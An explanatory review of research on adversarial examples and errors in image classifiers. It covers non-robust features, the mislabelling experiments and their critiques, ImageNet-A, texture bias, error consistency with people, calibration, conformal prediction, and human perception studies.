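They define a feature as any rule that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful when the worst allowed perturbation δ hits every image:

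average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test.

An invented example shows why accurate classifiers would rely on such features. Suppose a measure of ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a spread of 1, and a measure of faint texture averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a spread of 0.02. Ear shape alone would sort 84% of the animals correctly, and texture alone would sort practically all of them. If the measures vary independently along bell curves, the most accurate weighted sum gives each measure a weight equal to its average for cats divided by the square of its spread. Ear shape then gets a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 250. A typical cat scores 26, but lowering its texture measure by 0.11 brings the score down to −1.5, so the classifier labels it a dog.

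Ilyas and colleagues analysed this situation mathematically for data with a bell-shaped distribution. In their model, adversarial training acts as if every measure varied more than it does. This reduces the weight on texture, which can lower accuracy because texture is informative.

To test the idea on photographs, they tried to make training images that contain only robust features. They used an adversarially trained network as a filter because they could not list a network's features and delete the brittle ones. For each target image in the CIFAR-10 training set, they picked another training image at random. They adjusted this starting image in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same numbers as the target in the network's last layer before the scores. They then gave the result the target's label. Because the starting image was chosen at random, whatever was left of it did not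 help predict that label.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The limits in the table apply to the length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by a little over two brightness steps.

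| Training method and images | Unaltered test images | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller limit from about 4% to 48%, so the vulnerability must come at least partly from the data. However, the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one used as the filter.

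The gap is wider at 8/255, the limit that RobustBench uses. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at that limit in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is stranger. It tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
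2. They gave every training image a new label. In one version the label was random. In the other it was always the next label on the list, so every dog became a "frog" and every frog a "horse".
3. They perturbed each image, by a length of at most 0.5, so that the network gave it the new label. To people, the dogs still looked like dogs.
4. They trained a new network on the perturbed images and the new labels only.
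5. They tested this network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new network labelled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly after training with random labels, and 43.7% after training with shifted labels. Guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad labels, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% and 33.4% when they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10.

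The shifted labels gave lower accuracy but are better evidence. A network that had learned to recognise the visible animals from those images would call every dog a frog and get nearly all the test photographs wrong. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also appears in real photographs of frogs.

This could also explain transfer, since networks trained on the same kind of photographs would learn the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. The designs that learned more from these images were also, when trained in the ordinary way, more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

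### The dispute over the mislabelled images

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations were unnecessary. He trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, to only 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label all 50,000 training images. He then trained a new network only on the 18,768 images that the first had mislabelled, using the unaltered images and their wrong labels. The new network still labelled 49.7% of the test images correctly.

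In a second demonstration, a digit classifier assigned digits to photographs of clothing. A new network trained on these labelled photographs then identified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that a network's answers, even its wrong ones, contain information about what it has learned. Transferring one network's knowledge to another through its answers is called distillation, and on this view the mislabelling experiment is another example of it.

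Ilyas and colleagues accepted the demonstrations but not the conclusion. They argued that distilling features from one network's errors into a new network is what they had proposed, because the new network could learn nothing of value unless the errors followed real patterns. For example, a half-trained network might call a horse in a green field a "frog" because frogs often appear on green backgrounds. A new network that learns "green means frog" from this mistake has learned a useful feature. The distillation also worked between networks of different designs, so the new network cannot simply have copied the old one's weights.

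Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of robust features. He built ten provably robust features and trained a simple classifier on the random-label images using only those features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs, well above chance. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%; the 88% that Goh uses for comparison is the result for the nine-label ImageNet. The leak could therefore account for a larger part of the total than he suggested.

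With the shifted-label images, Goh's classifier reached 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in that version. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted labels partly to rule out this kind of leak.

A third objection, in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), is that the theory does not explain all adversarial examples. He constructed some that fool one network without transferring to others, and from which a new network can learn almost nothing. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment with such examples, accuracy fell to 11.3% for random labels and 7.8% for shifted ones. This result supports Ilyas and colleagues against Wallace, because the labels again came from a trained network, yet the new network learned very little from them. But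 it also shows that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features.

Crawford and colleagues call these examples "bugs" and estimated how common they are. They trained four more networks that differed from the target network only in their random starting weights, and measured how much a successful perturbation changed the four networks' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference between photographs of the two classes. A result near 1 means the perturbation also changes the other networks' classification, and a result near 0 means it exploits a quirk of the target network.

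The table shows the share of successful perturbations with a result below 0.1:

| Limit ε | Ordinary training | Training for flatness | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

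For an ordinary network, most of the smallest successful perturbations are bugs, but almost none of those at 8/255 are. This fits the earlier finding that the smallest successful perturbations transfer poorly and larger ones transfer well.

The middle column shows results for a training method that keeps the penalty low even when the weights shift slightly. This method removed many of the bugs, but the smallest change that could exploit a feature shared by the other networks stayed at about 0.013 per value. Adversarial training raised that minimum to 0.051. Bugs and non-robust features therefore seem to be separate weaknesses that respond to different training methods, although Crawford and colleagues think that many adversarial examples fall between the two.

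Robust and non-robust features may not be separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Crawford and colleagues found some support for this when a network trained on the filtered images went back to using non-robust features, which would be easy if the robust features contained them.

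*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the brittle patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as the features of natural images, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just the answers to one labelling task. Philosophers have taken up the separate question of whether the patterns belong to frogs or are artefacts of how networks process pictures.

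### How much of image space a label fills

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all possible images that a network confidently gives a particular label, such as those it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set with the same search from random noise that they ran on CLIP, stopping when the confidence passed 90%. Then they measured how many dimensions the samples spread over.

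Their main measure is the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of brightness values, and the λ's are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in every direction, d equals D. If they vary in only one direction, d is 1. The samples from networks differ greatly from photographs:

| Network | Photographs of one class | Images labelled confidently | Brightness values |
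|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 10 | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | about 20 | over 130,000 | 150,528 |
| CLIP | about 20 | over 135,000 | 150,528 |

Another measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It gives about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the network's set of confident images. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the confident images for every label fill nearly all of image space. Any photograph would then lie close to the set for every wrong label, and a small change would be enough to move it into any of these sets.

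For CLIP, the caption score takes the place of confidence, and the caption of meaningless letters served as a control. The images for that caption spread over almost as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom". The size of these sets therefore does not depend on the caption's meaning, which supports the idea that most of the confident region contains nothing recognisable.

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues used a toy model in which the confident set is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions. The average squared distance to it from a random point is roughly

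(D − d)/6 + (the larger of 0 and √(d/6) − R)²

where R is an average radius of the ellipsoid. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random brightness values. Every direction in which the ellipsoid is completely flat adds that amount, so an ellipsoid with more dimensions is closer. In their simulation with 3,072 values, the squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

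The toy model shows a trend but does not reproduce adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while a perturbation within 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image is at most 1.7 long, so the size and shape of a network's confident region must matter as well as its number of dimensions.

The evidence from real networks comes from 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers with robust accuracies from 0% to just over 70%. The more robust a classifier was, the fewer dimensions its confident sets had and the further they were from random noise. The sets' distances from photographs closely tracked their distances from noise. In the most robust networks the participation ratio fell to about 250, still far above the 10 or so for photographs. Their lowest-dimensional sets, with ratios of roughly 80 to 140, yielded a few samples recognisable as a deer, a dog or a horse. Nearly all the other samples looked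 like noise. ImageNet classifiers showed the same trends.

These are correlations. The more robust networks had undergone adversarial training, which could both push the wrong labels further away and shrink their sets, without either change causing the other. Robust accuracy can also rise substantially while the dimension stays high. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet the participation ratios of its ten sets ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

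The way the researchers drew their samples makes the dimensions harder to interpret. Their search started from random noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so we would expect a value like 3,060 if the search had barely changed the noise. This still means that noise needs very little change before the classifier confidently labels it "cat", but it also means that the dimension and the distance from noise partly measure the same thing.

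The comparison with people has a similar problem. A set of cat photographs is much smaller than the set of images that people would confidently call cats, because people would also accept each photograph with a little grain added or a few pixels altered. Such changes can go in any of the 3,072 directions. A fair comparison would need to sample the images people accept in the same way as the images the network accepts.

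### Where the explanations agree and compete

Several of these explanations can be true together. In the example with ear shape and texture, the best classifier is a weighted sum, so the effects of changes to the input add up. Because its boundary is flat, Ford and colleagues' formula gives the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. Texture is a non-robust feature, but it predicts the label, so training gives it a large weight.

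The explanations differ on what would remove the errors. An older proposal is that the errors come from overfitting, where the network has learned accidental patterns in its training images and would improve with better training. The mislabelling experiment is evidence against this, because accidental patterns would not help the network classify new photographs. Another proposal is that robust classification needs many more training images than ordinary classification. Ilyas and colleagues regard this as compatible with their view, since a network that gives up non-robust features has less information to learn from. Salvatore and colleagues note that extra images from image generators have improved adversarial training.

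Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features cannot fully explain why the errors lie so close, because robust networks shrink their entire confident sets instead of just ignoring some patterns. But if a network stopped responding to thousands of faint patterns, random noise would trigger it less often, and its confident sets might shrink as a result.

An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts by training a network to have small confident sets without using adversarial examples. If its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose, that would suggest set size is a cause of the vulnerability. If the sets shrank but the nearby errors remained, size would be a by-product. None of the 18 networks was trained directly to reduce dimension.

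Researchers could also apply the mislabelling test to the noise images that networks label confidently. They would train a new network on noise that an old one labels "cat", "truck" and so on, then test it on real photographs. The new network should do better than chance if the noise contains the old network's non-robust features. If it does no better, the sets of confidently labelled images would be mostly bugs.

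If classifiers depend on faint but useful patterns, the new errors that follow a change of detector or compression method should cluster in the classes whose patterns the change weakened or reversed. An observatory or a hospital could check this when it makes such a change.

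## How often unaltered photographs are misread, and with what confidence

Most scientists who use classifiers face no attacker, so they need to know how often a network misreads unaltered photographs. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) reports that Model Soups ViT-G, a very accurate ImageNet classifier, has an accuracy of 90.94% on ImageNet and 84.22% on ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs that researchers collected to resemble the first as closely as possible. The network got about one photograph in eleven wrong on the first set and one in six on the second.

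Some of these errors are debatable. ImageNet allows one correct label per photograph, but many photographs show objects from several classes. Even a careful person may confuse a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. Accuracy doesn't measure how bad the errors were or how confident the network was.

### Photographs chosen because a network fails on them

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for errors that nobody would debate. Their "natural adversarial examples" are ordinary photographs that people find easy and classifiers get wrong. The search went through existing pictures and changed none of them:

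1. The team downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had already labelled them. They chose classes that nobody should mix up, such as "Persian cat" and "candle".
2. They ran two versions of a network called ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if any crop got the right label, or if either network gave the right label a share above 15%.
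3. They kept at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx.
4. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them.

The team started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Filtering with the networks reduced these to 8,925, limiting repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452, and the students kept 80. The whole collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

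Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs of these classes correctly. On ImageNet-A they did much worse:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

None of these figures measures how often a network misreads photographs in general. ResNet-50 scores close to zero because the team threw away the photographs it got right. Even the 11% of dragonfly pictures that passed the first filter is not an error rate, because the rule about ten crops removed some photographs that the network would normally get wrong, and some of those that remained may have been mislabeled or shown no visible dragonfly.

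If other networks' errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, those networks would have labelled about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, as they do with normal photographs. DenseNet-121 labelled 2.2% correctly, so the two designs largely fail on the same pictures.

The selection of photographs for ImageNet-A favoured people over networks, which makes comparing their accuracy less fair. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students would label about 90% of the collection correctly, but the students had kept only the photographs that looked clear to them. Someone could presumably build the opposite collection, from photographs that a network labels correctly and people do not.

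The usual remedies for perturbations made little difference. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.7%, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50. Training on ten times as many photographs raised accuracy to 11.4%. A network trained on four fifths of ImageNet-A itself still got less than 2% of the remaining fifth right, which suggests the errors have many different causes.

Accuracy has risen a great deal since then. In 2022, Model Soups reported that a ViT-G network scored about 93% on ImageNet-A, slightly above the estimate for people. But running the same filter against a network that still gets one in six ImageNet-V2 photographs wrong would produce a new collection on which it scored close to zero.

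### Texture and shape

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and noticed that the networks often seemed to respond to an object's surroundings or surface. The networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. Successive pictures of one swimming alligator got labels such as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Cues that merely accompany the right label also mislead classifiers of medical images.

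Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the role of surface texture. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, for example giving a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71% confidence and the repainted version "Indian elephant" with 64%.

The team made 1,280 of these pictures from photographs and textures that all four of their networks had labelled correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose among 16 categories. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The measure is

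shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture do not count, although there were many of them, from people as well as networks.

| Who answered | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 81% |

The last row shows that the preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and the same network design learned to use shape when trained on these pictures. Shape is often unnecessary for classifying normal photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs,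 compared with 93% for a full ResNet-50.

Several later papers argue that the test exaggerates the preference for texture. In the combined pictures, the texture covers the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that when the background was whitened and then gradually restored, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that some of the textures contain outlines. The "bottle" texture, for instance, is a picture of many bottles side by side.

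These objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the contrast with people, who saw the same backgrounds and still chose the shape. Other kinds of training may also change the preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still favour texture on a small set of pictures whose shape and texture conflict, and that training with the help of language moves them towards shape. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators had a preference for shape similar to people's.

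### Whether networks and people fail on the same images

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make entirely different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which compares them image by image. It first works out how often two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would both be right or both be wrong by chance:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

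If c_obs is how often this actually happens, the error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their failures are unrelated. The measure does not depend on which wrong label each one gives.

Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly and a network labels 70 correctly. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10, so c_obs is 0.70. They would match by chance on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 of the images. The error consistency is therefore (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.21.

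On the pictures with conflicting texture and shape, κ averaged .331 between two people. It was .068, barely above chance, between ResNet-50 and a person, and .711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system. The two networks thus failed on the same images far more often than two people did, and their failures had little to do with people's.

This matters when someone uses a second opinion to check a label. If two observers each get 10% of images wrong, the share that both get wrong is 1% + 9% × κ. The table applies the measured values to this invented case:

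| Pair | κ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| ResNet-50 and a person | .068 | 1.6% |
| Two people | .331 | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | .711 | 7.4% |

A second network would miss nearly three quarters of the first network's errors, whereas a person would miss about a sixth. These fractions might differ for ordinary photographs, but they are hard to measure there. People and networks both get about 96% of clear pictures right when choosing among 16 categories, which leaves few errors to compare.

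Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found two other difficulties in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Observers with different accuracies can't have a κ of 1. In the example with 80 and 70 correct answers, the highest possible κ is 0.74, because the person must be right on at least ten images that the network gets wrong. Past comparisons often paired people with networks of very different accuracy, which would lower κ even if the two worked in similar ways. The measure is also noisy. With 400 images, the plausible values around a single κ span about 0.2, roughly the gap between people and machines in earlier work.

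Klein and colleagues reanalysed results for 52 networks with these uncertainties included. They found that people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the networks, but could not tell from the data whether many of the reported differences between networks were real.

Larger models make errors more like people's, but a gap remains. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of models trained on huge collections of web images, gives error consistencies with people between 0.15 and 0.45. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted pictures by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures with captions, had the most human-like errors overall, but no model came close to the agreement among people. Under severe blur or noise, the error consistency between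 people and convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-50, fell to almost zero.

The overlap was greater in the choice of wrong label. When mild distortions caused both a person and a model to misread a picture, several models chose the person's wrong label almost as often as another person did. A distorted picture can apparently lead people and models to the same wrong answer.

### Measuring calibration

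Whether these errors can slip into a catalogue depends on the confidence attached to them. To measure calibration, researchers sort test images into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each group. The table shows made-up results for 1,000 images:

| Average confidence | Images | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
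|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 700 | 644 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The calibration error is 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.067. Hendrycks and colleagues use a version that squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. For this table it comes to 0.069.

Better recognition does not guarantee better calibration. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) describes a test in which 19 models judged whether portraits were real and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In June 2026, the best models were about as accurate as adults in their twenties and thirties. With models added in July, AI surpassed these adults in accuracy but not in calibration.

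A perfectly calibrated network can still be nearly certain and wrong. Suppose it labels 10,000 images with 99% confidence, and 9,900 of the labels are right. The calibration error is zero, but 100 labels are wrong, with the same confidence as the rest. These errors need not be scattered at random. All 100 could come from one faulty detector, so that every confident label from that detector is wrong.

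Rare objects make the problem worse. If one image in 10,000 contained a gravitational lens, a program that answered "no lens" for every image with 99.99% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, even though it would miss every lens.

Calibration also holds only for a particular source of images. Results on ImageNet-A cannot show that a network's confidence is poorly calibrated in general, because the filter removed the images the network labeled correctly. If a perfectly calibrated network gives 1,000 labels with 90% confidence, about 100 of them are wrong. If someone keeps only the images with those 100 labels, the network is wrong on every image in the collection despite its 90% confidence.

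### Confidence far from the training images

A network recalibrated on familiar images can still be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that common networks become almost certain of some label when an input is far enough from their training data. The proof covers networks built from weighted sums and a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero.

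Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is an exact weighted sum of the input values. Multiplying all of an image's values by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that has no end in that direction. There, every score changes at a constant rate as the multiplier grows. Unless two labels have exactly the same weights in that region, one score almost always becomes the largest, and its lead grows without limit.

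Suppose three scores are 2t, 1.5t and t at distance t. The softmax formula gives the first label a share of 51% at distance 1, 92% at distance 5 and 99.3% at distance 10. A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all scores by a fixed number chosen on held-back images. After dividing by 2, the first label's share would still reach 99.3%, but at distance 20.

Real images cannot go infinitely far because brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not determine how confident a network will be about any actual picture. It does show that confidence does not naturally fade as inputs become stranger. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images labelled with over 90% confidence fill nearly all dimensions of image space, which suggests that high confidence is also common within the limits of brightness.

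### What detectors and prediction sets guarantee

A detector of unfamiliar images is meant to flag pictures that fit none of the labels. The simplest one flags every image for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold flags 5% of a large held-back sample of familiar images, it will flag about 5% of new familiar images from the same source. There is no such guarantee for the share of unfamiliar images it catches, because that share depends on what those images look like, which nobody knows in advance.

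Hendrycks and colleagues built a second collection, ImageNet-O, to test such detectors. It has 2,000 photographs of things that are not on ImageNet's list of 1,000 labels, such as a *Tyrannosaurus*, chosen because ResNet-50 labelled them with high confidence. The team mixed them with photographs of things on the list and ranked the mixture by each classifier's confidence. A perfect detector would score 100% and a random ranking would score 16.7%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DeiT-base scored 24.8%. ResNet-50's result follows from how the team chose the photographs, but DeiT-base was not used to choose them and still did only slightly better than chance.

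Some detectors have stronger proofs. In 2019, Meinke and Hein designed a network whose confidence provably falls towards an even split among the labels as images get further from the training data. The proof depends on a mathematical model of where the training data lie. It gives no protection against images of unfamiliar objects that lie close to the training data, as an image of a *Tyrannosaurus* may lie close to those labelled "triceratops" in ImageNet.

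Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels. Suppose an astronomer has 99 labelled galaxies that the network was not trained on. She records the share that the network gives to each galaxy's correct label, and finds the value that 90 of the 99 shares meet or exceed. If this value is 0.08, the prediction set for a new galaxy contains every label with a share of at least 0.08. A galaxy with shares of 0.844 for "spiral", 0.114 for "elliptical" and 0.042 for "merging" gets the set "spiral or elliptical".

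The set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct label. If the new galaxy and the 99 old ones are ranked by the share of their correct labels, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the top 90. This holds for any network, however badly calibrated, although a poor network will produce large sets that do little to narrow down the label.

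It assumes exchangeability, which means that the new galaxy could have swapped places with any of the 99 without changing the odds. This assumption fails when the new galaxy comes from a new telescope, a fainter sample or a deliberate search for errors, or when an object's correct label is not on the list.

The guarantee is also an average over all galaxies. A 90% guarantee could hold even if the set always contained the correct label for spirals and never did for a rarer type that makes up a tenth of the sample. Astronomers can get a guarantee for each type by calibrating each label separately, but they need enough labelled examples of the rare types to do so.

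### Discarding labels with low confidence

People who build catalogues commonly drop every label whose confidence falls below a threshold. In the made-up table of 1,000 images, a threshold of 0.9 would leave 700 labels and reduce the error rate from 16.1% to 8.0%. It would remove 105 of the 161 errors, along with 195 correct labels. This practice makes sense when confidence separates correct labels from wrong ones reasonably well.

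The remaining 56 errors are the confident ones. Raising the threshold again would separate them from the correct labels only if their confidence was lower, and often it isn't. On ImageNet-O, discarding pictures based on ResNet-50's confidence would have worked no better than discarding them at random. Most of the altered digits that fooled one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks would also have passed a threshold of 0.9.

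People can estimate how common such errors are by checking a random sample of the labels that passed the threshold. If all 300 labels in a sample are right, the error rate among the confident labels is probably below 1%, since at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would contain no errors only about one time in twenty. The sample has to cover every part of the catalogue, including the faint galaxies and the images from the new detector, and the people checking it have to be able to tell which label is right.

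## Experiments that put the same images to people

Calling an image an adversarial example assumes that people would still recognize what it shows. In the panda example, the researchers looked at the two pictures themselves and saw the same animal in both. Since 2018, several teams have tested the assumption on thousands of participants, using altered photographs, fooling images and images designed to make networks disagree.

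Nearly everyone seems to share the network's errors in some of these experiments, and nobody does in others. Much of the difference comes from how long people could look at the images, how much the images were changed and which answers people could give.

### Photographs shown for a fifteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people. Each session used one pair of labels: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. A photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of visual noise, and the participant pressed one of two buttons.

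The team calculated each perturbation against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to transfer to another. They also put a filter in front of each network that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255 of its range, which is large enough for people to see.

Visible noise makes any picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which kept it just as strong but no longer lined up with the photograph. The upside-down version changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the upright version than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reports the same experiment again, puts the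 difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In the cat and dog sessions, only 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright version.

In another condition, neither available answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". If the perturbation only degraded the image, people would choose the target label half the time. They chose it more often than that for all three pairs of labels, though the effect was clear only in their faster answers.

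Because participants had only two buttons to choose from, we cannot tell whether someone who answered "dog" saw a dog or saw a blur and guessed. The short exposure also matters, since Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, and found error rates of 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They concede that such a strong perturbation may simply cover the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog.

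### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that other researchers had made to fool networks without considering human vision. In seven of the eight experiments, they told participants that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers and asked them to guess its answer. In the other, they asked "What is this?" They recruited 400 people for the last experiment and 200 for each of the others.

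They mainly reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated the average share of images on which a participant matched the machine. The table gives both:

| Images | Choice offered | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
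|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 images like television static | Which of the 8 fits a given label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
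| 100 altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a disturbed corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 objects with altered surfaces | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses blindly will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues point out that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test, because 26% would get at least two matches and 37% would get exactly one. The 335 real participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on about five images on average, and none matched it on half.

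That is still nearly five times the chance rate, and average agreement is above chance in every row. People could evidently see something in many of the images that fit the network's label. The wording of the question made no difference, so they were not relying on special insight into machines.

### How the list of labels changes the result

A person choosing from a list can pick a label without recognising the image, by ruling out the labels that fit worse. Suppose a participant sees only that a pattern is orange and curved, and five of the 48 labels, including the one the network chose, name orange, curved things. If she chooses between the network's label and another selected at random, she will pick the network's about 96% of the time, because the other label rarely fits. If she chooses from all 48, she will pick it 20% of the time. If she has to type her own label, she might never name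 it, even though she sees the same thing in each case.

Dujmović and colleagues tested this with 200 people and ten of the 48 fooling images. Half chose between the network's label and three random ones, and matched the network on 49.8% of images. The other half chose between the network's label and three that the researchers had picked for sharing some visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement in this second group was 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

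These alternatives were chosen to tempt people, so the choice of options shaped the 28.5% result as much as it shaped the 74.2% result. It would be fairer to ask people to name the images freely and let them answer "nothing", but neither team did this. The experiment does show that the network was more certain than people were. It had put more than 99% of its confidence on "volcano" with all 1,000 labels available, including the tempting ones, while people with four options were close to guessing.

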